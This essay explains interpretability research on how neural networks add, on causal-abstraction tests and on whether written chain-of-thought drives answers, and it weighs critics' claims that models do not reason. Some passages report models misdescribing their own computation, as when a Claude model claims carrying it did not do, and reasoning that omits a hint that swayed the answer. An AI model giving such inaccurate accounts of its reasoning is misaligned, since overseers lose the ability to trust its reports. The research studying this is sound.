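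The networks soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others, as a partial table would. After about 10,000 passes through the same training pairs, accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving for vacation.

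Nanda and colleagues then worked out how one of the trained networks adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once. On one of them, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a full turn apart, or about 44.6 degrees, so 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees, leaving out full turns.

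The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If w is the size of a step, a is 100 and b is 50, these are

cos(wa) = −0.768,  sin(wa) = 0.640

cos(wb) = 0.341,  sin(wb) = 0.940

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.86

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) ≈ −0.50

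The angle with this cosine and sine is 210.3 degrees, which is where 37 lies. The network doesn't have to subtract 113 separately, because 113 steps around the circle always lead back to the starting point.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for 37 and lower for every other number. But 29 and 45 are only about 3 degrees away from 37 on this circle, and both score 0.998. The other circles have steps of different sizes, so 29 and 45 are at different distances from 37 on them. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total, and 29 and 45 would score about 1.4 each.

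There is good evidence that the network works this way. Sums of these five cosines account for 95 percent of the variation in its scores. When the researchers removed the five circles from the network's calculations, its accuracy fell to chance, but it did slightly better when they removed everything at other frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues also used the circles to follow the change during training. The network first memorized the training pairs. The rotation procedure then formed gradually, while accuracy on new pairs was still low, so for part of training the network contained both a partial table of memorized answers and a procedure. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when the memorized answers faded. They faded because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every weight a little. Grokking did not occur without a rule of this kind, probably because memorizing takes separate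 weights for each pair, while the same circles work for every pair.

The trained network still looks up the position of each of the 113 numbers on each of five circles. But it has no entry for any pair of numbers, so it isn't a table of sums. Its organization also differs from the human procedure. A child might add hours by moving a finger round a clock face, whereas the network uses all five circles at once and multiplies cosines.

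Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking against the view that language models are real-world approximations of Block's lookup machine. Grokking shows that training on outputs alone can replace a table with a procedure. It is weaker evidence about what language models do, because this network trained on the same set of fewer than 4,000 sums, repeated thousands of times, and had nothing else to learn.

### The Clock and the Pizza

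Another network can learn the same sums but use its circles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the rotation procedure, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used a procedure they call the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all come to 1. Their midpoints lie on a single line, which runs through the center and crosses the rim halfway between 12 and 1. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, so the clock face divides into slices like a pizza.

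The two procedures score a possible answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so on one circle the Pizza scores the correct answer nearly four times higher for the first sum than for the second. It fails completely when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the center. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, so the network needs several circles, where a pair nearly opposite on one can be closer together on another. When the researchers left a Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, while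 a Clock network with three got them all right.

The researchers could tell the procedures apart by their side effects, much as psychologists use response times. In the Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. The researchers also calculated how moving either of the two points slightly would affect the output. Since the Pizza procedure uses only the midpoint, moving one point has the same effect as moving the other. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the result was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock network.

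The difference came from a small change in design. Transformers have a component called attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to the calculation at another position. Attention lets a network multiply one quantity by another, which the Clock requires. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network learned the Pizza, which needs only absolute values. Gradually changing the strength of attention or the width of the network could cause a sharp switch from one procedure to the other. Some networks learned neither procedure and instead placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

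The Clock and Pizza networks, like Block's humans and Martians, behave alike but process information differently. Whether they share an organization depends on the level of description. They share one at a general level, since both place the numbers on circles, combine them into something that depends on a + b, and compare the result with each possible answer. At a more detailed level they differ, because the Clock network combines the numbers by multiplying and the Pizza network by taking midpoints.

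### Sums inside a language model

A language model learns to add from text that covers many other subjects, so its method is harder to isolate. Two accounts from 2024 and 2025 seem at first to disagree. Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and together favor the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a line for overall size, and add by rotation.

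Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, help reconcile the two. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on ordinary sums and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does not use a circle with 12 positions, even though months repeat in a cycle of 12 and networks trained on modular addition use circles of this kind.

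The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, and it never answered with a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. In some cases, the model computed the correct sum but still gave the wrong answer. It got "twenty months after October" wrong, but its internal state often contained the correct total, 30, which it then converted into the wrong month.

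The sum itself appears on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, the numbers 5, 15 and 95 share a position. The table shows how such circles could identify the answer to 36 + 59 if the model scored each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one and weighted all the circles equally.

| Period | 95 | 94 or 96 | 85 or 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
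| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | −1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Total | 6 | 3.06 | 3.12 |

The circles with short periods rule out neighbors such as 94, and those with long periods rule out numbers with the wrong tens digit. All six periods divide 100, so 195 would score the same as 95. This may explain why the model sometimes answered 114 when the researchers copied a state containing 14 into an ordinary sum.

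Much of the calculation takes place in 28 neurons, 0.2 percent of those in one layer of the model. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they instead switched off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86 percent. Two of the 28 deal with whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighboring numbers, as one would expect from removing the first row of the table.

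Each of these neurons looks like a heuristic, because it responds to a simple pattern such as an hour that is a multiple of five. But the combined output of neurons with the same period gives the sum's position on the circle for that period. Nikankin's description therefore fits the individual neurons, while the helix account fits what groups of them do. This is an alternative organization, though its periods partly reflect the base-10 numerals in human text. A table of sums would not explain why the network uses the same neurons for hours, weekdays and months.

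Anthropic researchers found a similar division of labor in 2025, when they traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed the last digit. Together, these can determine the answer. If the first path narrows the sum to between 90 and 99, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

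Children sometimes estimate a sum and check its last digit, but the schoolbook method works differently. To add 36 and 59, it adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1 into the tens column. We could distinguish the two methods by replacing the result of 6 + 9 with the result of 6 + 2, which ends in 8 and has no carry. A system using the schoolbook method would then answer 88, because the tens column would lose its extra 1. A system that computes the estimate and the last digit separately would answer 98 if its estimate stayed in the nineties.

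When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it incorrectly described using the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. A model can learn to explain carrying from the many explanations in its training text, and it can learn to add from examples of sums. The usual training score doesn't require the explanation to match the method the model uses. We therefore can't use a model's description of its method as evidence that it shares our organization.

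### How to test for a particular algorithm

The experiments so far mostly began with a network and ended with a description of its method. Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and test whether a network implements it. These tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory for comparing a network and an algorithm by how they respond to interventions. In one of its standard examples, from *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the designers of a small network chose its weights by hand to match an algorithm. A trained network of the same shape is harder to assess, because looking at its weights doesn't reveal whether it implements the algorithm.

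The first step is to write down the algorithm and name its intermediate results, such as the carry in two-digit addition. Next, researchers need a mapping from states of the network to values of the carry. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that the way people use the network already fixes the meanings of its inputs and outputs. Researchers still have to discover the mappings for everything in between and check them by experiment.

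The check uses two sums, 27 + 64 = 91, where the carry is 1, and 18 + 11 = 29, where it is 0. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but use the carry from 18 + 11, the answer is 81. While the network is working on 27 + 64, the researchers replace the part of its state that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from its run on 18 + 11. If the network then answers 81, it passes the test. The proportion of such tests it passes measures how well it matches the algorithm.

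In a trained network, the carry probably won't have its own neurons, so a program searches for a suitable mapping, adjusting it until the network passes as many tests as possible. In the simplest version, the program only rotates the network's state, a long list of numbers that we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Rotating the state means describing the same point with a new set of axes, one of which might stand for the carry.

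### When the mapping does the work

The search can succeed too easily. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. The proof assumes that no two inputs leave the network in the same internal state, so every state still contains full information about its input. It also assumes that every possible output can be reached from some state, that the network gets the task right, and that it is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers.

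These assumptions are powerful because they let the mapping do the arithmetic. If the state contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the carry from it. If some state leads to every output, the mapping can also find one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network then passes every test because of the mapping, just as the worm's nervous system walked like a fly because of the trained decoder.

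Sutter and colleagues tested this worry in experiments, so it is not purely theoretical like Putnam's rock. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one of them. The researchers trained neural networks as flexible mappings to match this algorithm to language models of various sizes. The mappings succeeded perfectly even on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

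One of the models had 410 million weights and began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Simpler mappings worked only later, and rotations came close only when training was complete. A match with a flexible mapping was therefore no evidence that the model had learned the task, though the amount of flexibility needed for a match did reflect what it had learned. But even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they may also have performed part of the computation.

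### A carry that the model doesn't use

Allowing only simple mappings is not enough, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They looked for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. Rotations had failed to find a carry there. The researchers then made the mapping slightly more flexible by letting it stretch and skew two of the new axes after rotating the state. With this mapping, they found a "carry" that passed most of the tests.

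An imaginary adding machine illustrates what had gone wrong. It has a small light that comes on whenever a sum needs a carry, but the light has no effect on the rest of the machine. A separate dial raises or lowers the answer. Someone could define a quantity that combines the light with the dial, so that changing the light from on to off also turns the dial down by 10. In tests, this quantity would behave exactly like a carry, although the machine never uses the light to add.

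Sutter and colleagues call such a quantity a parasite feature. It combines a direction in the network's state that distinguishes two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that linear mappings, which can rotate, stretch and skew the state but not bend it, can produce parasite features if the two kinds of input are far enough apart. Rotations can also produce them under stricter conditions.

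Two further results indicate that Llama does not use the supposed carry to add. When the researchers removed the two axes thought to hold it, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. Removing two random axes had about the same effect. The researchers could also make the direction that distinguishes carrying from non-carrying sums change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would make no sense if the model used that direction as a carry. In another experiment, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have.

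Llama may still have a carry. A network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the model might represent a carry in a form that linear mappings can't find. But present evidence for the carry is much weaker than for the circles, so Llama does not appear to add by the schoolbook method. Removing the 28 neurons that write to the circles ruined most of the model's sums. Feucht and colleagues also located the circles using ordinary sums and then used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make these changes very strong, so the circles may not be the model's only record of the sum.

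### Which mappings to trust

Chalmers requires each part of a computation to have its own region. This rule would exclude the parasite carry, but it would also exclude genuine matches. For example, researchers found that a trained network compared two pairs of objects by first checking whether each pair matched, but they could see this only after rotating the network's state.

Linear mappings are a common compromise. One argument for them is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information, so a linear mapping is more likely to find something the network uses. However, small networks that repeat sequences of symbols have learned to store them in forms that no linear mapping captures. Allowing only linear mappings can therefore miss real structure, and it can also let in structure that isn't real, as with the false carry. If more complicated mappings are allowed,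 researchers must decide how much complexity to accept for a better match, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide.

Another proposal is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, the match largely disappeared. Geiger and colleagues think this kind of test matters most. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair separately should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If an algorithm correctly predicts what a system will do with new material, it probably describes something about how the system works. Some evidence for this comes from language models, where knowing which internal states a model uses for a task has helped researchers predict when it will fail on unusual versions of it.

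Testing on new sums is not a complete safeguard, since the parasite carry also worked on sums outside the set used to find it. It failed a second test, because the model went on adding after researchers removed it. A convincing match should therefore hold on new sums, and removing it should disrupt the model's addition. It should also disappear when researchers apply the same mapping method to an untrained network. Such a mapping could still be wrong, but it would be much harder to produce by accident.

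These standards are good enough for explaining how a network adds, but less satisfactory for the argument that a mind survives any change that preserves its organization. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count even very complicated mappings as implementations, and to say that only some of them give good explanations. What counts as a good explanation depends partly on what people want to predict, but whether a system reasons presumably doesn't. If every mapping counts, a network that adds by rotation also implements the schoolbook method, and it becomes far too easy for a system to have the same organization as a reasoner.

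The invariance argument therefore needs a restriction on mappings that doesn't depend on our interests. One possibility is to count an intermediate result only if the system's own later steps use it. This would include the circles in Llama, which the model's answers depend on, and exclude the false carry. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a definition that works for networks whose parts overlap as much as a language model's do. Until someone does, anyone who claims that a language model shares a person's organization should state which intermediate results the two have in common, and what happens to the model's answers when researchers change or remove them.

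## Whether a model's written reasoning does the work it appears to do

The Claude model that wrongly said it had carried the 1 gave that explanation after it had answered. Written reasoning comes before the answer and can affect it, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as a series of steps that follow logically from one another to a sound conclusion. A model's written reasoning looks like this, but the steps may not cause the answer in the way their content suggests.

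Suppose a model writes "6 × 47 = 282, 30 × 47 = 1,410" before it answers that 47 × 36 is 1,692. The network might have already computed 1,692, so that the text has no effect on the answer. It might use the text as working memory, reading 282 back and adding it to 1,410. Or the text might help regardless of its meaning, because writing anything gives the network more computation before it has to answer.

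Researchers can test these possibilities by altering the text. If they change 282 to 292, a model that uses the text as working memory should answer 1,702. If the text is decoration, deleting it should not change the answer. If only the extra computation matters, a row of dots should help as much as the sums.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, partway through their reasoning and tried to predict their final answers. They used a probe, a small program trained to read the answer from a model's internal activity. They also made the model answer immediately and asked another model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

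On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. With DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, as they should if the model was working out the answer while it wrote. The contrast between the two tests was smaller with GPT-OSS.

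A probe can find an answer that the model is still checking, so finding it early doesn't prove that the rest of the text is unnecessary. But when Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, they cut up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, so most of that text was unnecessary. On GPQA-Diamond they could cut only up to 30 percent.

### Changing a step

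In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) edited the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights. They started with correct answers that had at least three steps, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

| Test | Accuracy before the change | Followed the error |
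|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning goes from decorative to "load-bearing" as tasks get harder for the model. The table alone is weak support, because they changed numbers in GSM8K but arguments in the other tests, so difficulty was not the only difference. But when they changed numbers in the harder arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma followed the error 64.5 percent of the time. This is better evidence that the model uses its written reasoning as working memory, since a wrong number in an early step has to pass through later calculations to affect the answer.

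Many of their other changes asserted a wrong answer or ruled out the right one. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 32 billion weights tend to follow an answer stated in the text instead of deriving it again from the steps. Gemma may sometimes have done the same. Human checkers also found that the scoring had exaggerated the problem on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put the rate of followed errors at 24 percent instead of 44, still above the 15 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K.

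Low rates are also ambiguous, because Gemma could still see the question and could have recomputed the altered step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step often had little effect, and attributed this to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from other steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) allows for this by testing a step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with their numbers altered as well. A step that matters only in the second test serves as a backup for the earlier steps.

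Training also makes a difference. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed only 16.8 percent of the errors on BIG-Bench Hard. It may have relied less on the text, or it may have been better at catching mistakes, which would still involve using the text.

The clearest case of written steps serving as working memory comes from *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, in which Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to multiply by writing out each digit and carry. With the written steps it was nearly perfect, but without them it had trouble even with three-digit numbers. When the researchers changed a carry from 2 to 4 partway through 8,493 × 7, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is the correct result for the altered carry. The words around the numbers mattered little, since a model trained on steps without words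 like "carry" did about as well.

Not every change had the expected effect. When the model multiplied 7,967 by 1, it copied 7,967 even though the researchers had changed a carry from 0 to 9. It evidently used the written carries only when the multiplication required them.

Researchers have not found convincing evidence that Llama carries digits internally, but this model writes out its carries. Its written steps follow the schoolbook method, even if the network produces each step in some other way. Its computation is therefore organized like a child's long multiplication at the level of written steps, but perhaps not at any finer level. Its training consisted of exactly such examples, so it shows what written reasoning can do but is not evidence of what is typical.

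### Dots and borrowed traces

In some cases the content of the text makes no difference. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting numbers or the alphabet between a question and the place for its answer, and gave the models no chance to reason in words. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 percent, and Kimi K2's rose from 18 to 36 percent. In a simplified version of one problem, the variables ab and da are given as 51 and 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. It must work out that da is 81 before it can answer 164, but 81 appears nowhere on the page.

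The researchers could often read such intermediate values from DeepSeek's internal activity at the dots. In 82 percent of correctly answered problems, the value was among the two numbers their method ranked highest. They then replaced the activity at the dots with activity from a similar problem with a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer in about 35 percent of cases, and in 6 percent the model gave the other problem's answer exactly. The model uses the dots to store and process values, even though they mean nothing to a reader.

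Dots are not a general substitute for written steps. They raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21 to 24 percent when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The model's internal activity also looked different. With dots, the intermediate values were spread over many positions, whereas with written reasoning each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues compared these patterns only visually and on one task, so they don't claim that the underlying algorithms differ.

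Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models on steps that had nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, taught small transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path and a record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, had explored the maze. At every stage, A* picks the open cell with the lowest value of

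f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the number remaining. Because A* has exact rules, the researchers could check every line a model wrote.

They then made a second training set by shuffling the records, so that each maze came with the search record of a different one. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0 percent of new mazes. A model trained with matching records solved 79.9 percent, and one trained with mismatched records solved 83.3 percent. When the training mazes were of a type that can contain loops, the model trained with mismatched records solved 89.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained with matching ones. Even a model trained with matching records sometimes wrote an invalid search and then gave a correct path.

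The text helped these models even when it didn't describe the maze they were solving. Perhaps they computed the path internally while they wrote, as DeepSeek did over the dots, though Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test this. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the records, accuracy fell at first and then rose again. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. The initial fall also suggests that models trained mostly on correct records made some use of the records' content.

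Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text need not have a meaning people can interpret. *Position* (2025), from the same group, argues that researchers should stop describing such text as reasoning or thinking. It reports that training on incorrect steps also beat training on correct ones in a question-answering experiment. This is a good reason not to assume that a readable explanation caused an answer. It is less convincing as a general account of written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues' model did use the numbers it wrote, and we can infer little about such a model from one that learned to do without the meaning of its text.

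### A block puzzle in disguise

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model has to learn what words mean as it goes along. The task is the block-stacking puzzle Blocks World with misleading names for its actions and conditions. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block with nothing on top of it is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The rules allow attacking a block only if it is a province and a planet and there is harmony. A solver can work out from such rules what attacking a block does.

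The researchers tested QwQ-32B, a model trained to write long reasoning. It solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of those with "attack", and its successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. It did worse when the action names belonged together, solving 5 percent with "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", probably because the gardening meanings got in the way. The researchers left one version with random strings out of their main analysis because QwQ recognized it as Blocks World.

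To see how the model represented an action, the researchers averaged its internal activity wherever the action's name appeared and subtracted the average for all the actions. They then compared versions of the puzzle that used different words for the same action, such as "attack" and "illuminate" for picking up a block. During roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the representations of these two words became more alike while those of different actions moved apart, so the model was coming to represent each word by its role in the puzzle.

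The researchers also intervened in the model's activity early in its reasoning about new puzzles, mixing in representations from late in successful solutions. In the version with "attack", accuracy rose from 33 percent to about 43, one of the largest gains, at the best of several layers of the network. Across 14 versions, the average gains that reached statistical significance were only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

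In a further control, the researchers swapped the representations so that one action received another's. Accuracy still improved in the later layers, about as much as with the right representations. The adapted representations probably help a little, but it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on matching each word to its own role.

QwQ's base model, which had not been trained to reason, went through similar changes when it read QwQ's text. The changes therefore don't require reasoning training, only a long enough text about the puzzle. This suggests that the text acts as a kind of working memory and that its meaning matters, because what the model writes about attacking blocks affects how it later represents "attack". The evidence is indirect, since the researchers changed the model's internal activity and not the text. A better test would be to replace the early reasoning with dots,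 or with equally long reasoning about a different puzzle, and check whether the representation of "attack" still changes.

### Influences that the text leaves out

A model's written steps can cause its answer but omit what led the model to write them. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model.

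The measured rate depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, and only 11.8 percent had no acknowledgment of the hint in either the reasoning or the final reply.

An omitted hint doesn't show that the text is decoration. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, collected reasoning that models had written after seeing a hint but that, according to an automatic judge, didn't mention it. They put this text after the original question, without the hint, and measured

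p(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written without it)

For the professor's hint, the written reasoning alone made the hinted answer more likely in each of three small models on each of three sets of questions. The hint had apparently changed the arguments, which then changed the answer. The judge missed about two-thirds of the mentions the researchers found by hand, so some of these texts may have mentioned the professor. But the experiment shows how written reasoning could affect an answer while giving an incomplete account of where that answer came from.

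People's accounts of their own reasoning can be inaccurate too. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers says that thinking out loud "often (not always!)" gives some insight into a person's reasoning. He sees at least an analogy with a model's written reasoning, because in both cases the intermediate steps feed back into the process. Someone swayed by a professor's remark might sincerely mention only the arguments that came to mind afterwards, and those arguments might still have led to the conclusion. We wouldn't say that this person hadn't reasoned, so a model's failure to mention a hint is a poor basis for saying that the model didn't reason.

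## Which sense critics of language models intend

A critic who denies that language models reason may mean that the models retrieve stored answers, or that they work answers out in the wrong way. Searle would add that even the right organization isn't enough. Evidence against one of these charges may not bear on the others. Several prominent critics make more than one charge, and some have changed theirs as models improved.

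### Parrots and meaning

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences of text "without any reference to meaning". A year earlier, Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn what language means. Their main charge is therefore that a model's words have no connection to the world, rather than that the model memorizes text, and it would apply even to a model that never repeated a sentence from its training text.

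In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) distinguish two objections that are easily confused. One is that a model receives only text and has never seen a rainbow or held a hammer. The other is that training rewards a model for predicting words, not for representing anything. The second objection is weak because we can infer little about how a system performs a task from the fact that it was trained on that task.

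Training on sequences can produce an internal model of what the sequences are about, as it did in a network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe could itself have computed the board from a record of the moves. But the researchers also changed the activity that represented a square's state, and the network's moves changed as they would if the square had been different.

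The moves in a game of Othello completely determine the board, whereas no amount of text completely determines what a rainbow looks like. The Othello experiment therefore doesn't answer the objection about meaning. Any other discovery about the inside of a text-only model may not answer it either, because the objection concerns the model's lack of connection to the world outside it. Critics who make this objection should say whether it also applies to a model trained on images or one that controls a robot.

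### From retrieval to unreadable steps

Subbarao Kambhampati's charge has changed most clearly. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he says that models perform "universal approximate retrieval". On his account, they rebuild likely text word by word, so they can't reliably memorize complete answers, but they don't plan either. His evidence was that GPT-4 solved about 30 percent of ordinary Blocks World puzzles, and its score fell sharply when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects. Conventional planning programs could still solve the disguised puzzles.

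This is a good test because it defines success in advance. Newer models have done much better on it. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for large puzzles even when researchers had rewritten Blocks World as a network of numbered nodes. One could reply that the model had learned to retrieve more abstract patterns, and Kambhampati's claim that further training on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval allows for this. But if everything a system learns from examples counts as retrieval, the charge cannot distinguish retrieval from learned planning, and it would also apply to people who learned to plan by practicing.

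The same essay sets a stricter standard for organization. Kambhampati says that finding a shortcut isn't reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct. Two studies from his laboratory had found that models did worse when they checked their own solutions, so he recommended leaving the checking to a separate program. By his standard, a model that finds a proof and sends it to a proof checker might have done no reasoning. That seems too strict, because a checker can confirm a proof without being able to find one, and people also act on conclusions they couldn't prove.

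*Position*, which Kambhampati wrote with colleagues, first credits models that write long intermediate text with recent advances in planning and problem solving. It sets aside the question of "human-like reasoning" as hard to define. It argues that the text doesn't lead to the answer in any logically interpretable sense, and that readers shouldn't trust an answer just because the text looks sensible. This criticism applies to the text, not to everything that happens in the network, and *Position* explicitly exempts research on how the text helps the model itself.

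Two results are good reasons not to treat long, fluent text as a sign of careful thought. Kambhampati's group trained a model on complicated mazes and then gave it a space with no walls, where the A* search it had learned to imitate would need hardly any steps. The model often wrote extremely long search records and ran out of room. In a human study, participants who saw the intermediate text, or a summary of it, became more willing to accept wrong answers.

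*Position* suggests that intermediate text is a learned addition to the prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, A is useful when

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

The inequality probably holds for most useful intermediate text, but it doesn't explain why the text is useful. It holds both for a row of dots that gives the network time to compute and for a correctly written carry that the network reads and adds to the next column. Kambhampati's charge is correct about the dots but not about the carry.

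Valmeekam and colleagues ask for evidence, "beyond circumstantial", that the text corresponds to internal computations. In the small model that multiplied by writing out its carries, changing a carry usually changed the product in the expected way, which is close to the evidence they ask for. Similar results for large models on a wide range of problems would refute the charge as a general claim.

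### Different from us, or not reasoning?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's criticism is mainly about organization. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says that models learn and reason very differently from humans. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she argues from the models' strange and inconsistent errors that any "world models" they have "are not like ours".

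She also warns about memorization and shortcuts. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. Another model could answer questions about diagrams in scientific papers without being given the diagrams.

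Mitchell rightly presents these as reasons to run control experiments. They don't show that models never reason. Differing from humans doesn't show this either, since Block's Martians also differ from us and still reason. Mitchell doesn't seem to disagree. An AI system solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way, which she calls creative, and she doubts that there is a single notion of real understanding.

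Another of her examples counts more strongly against models. They can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it. A person who invented the story would use the same knowledge of its characters for both tasks. If a model has no such shared knowledge, its organization is a little like Block's table's. Researchers could test this by looking for an internal record of a character's job, changing it, and checking whether both the story and the later answers change.

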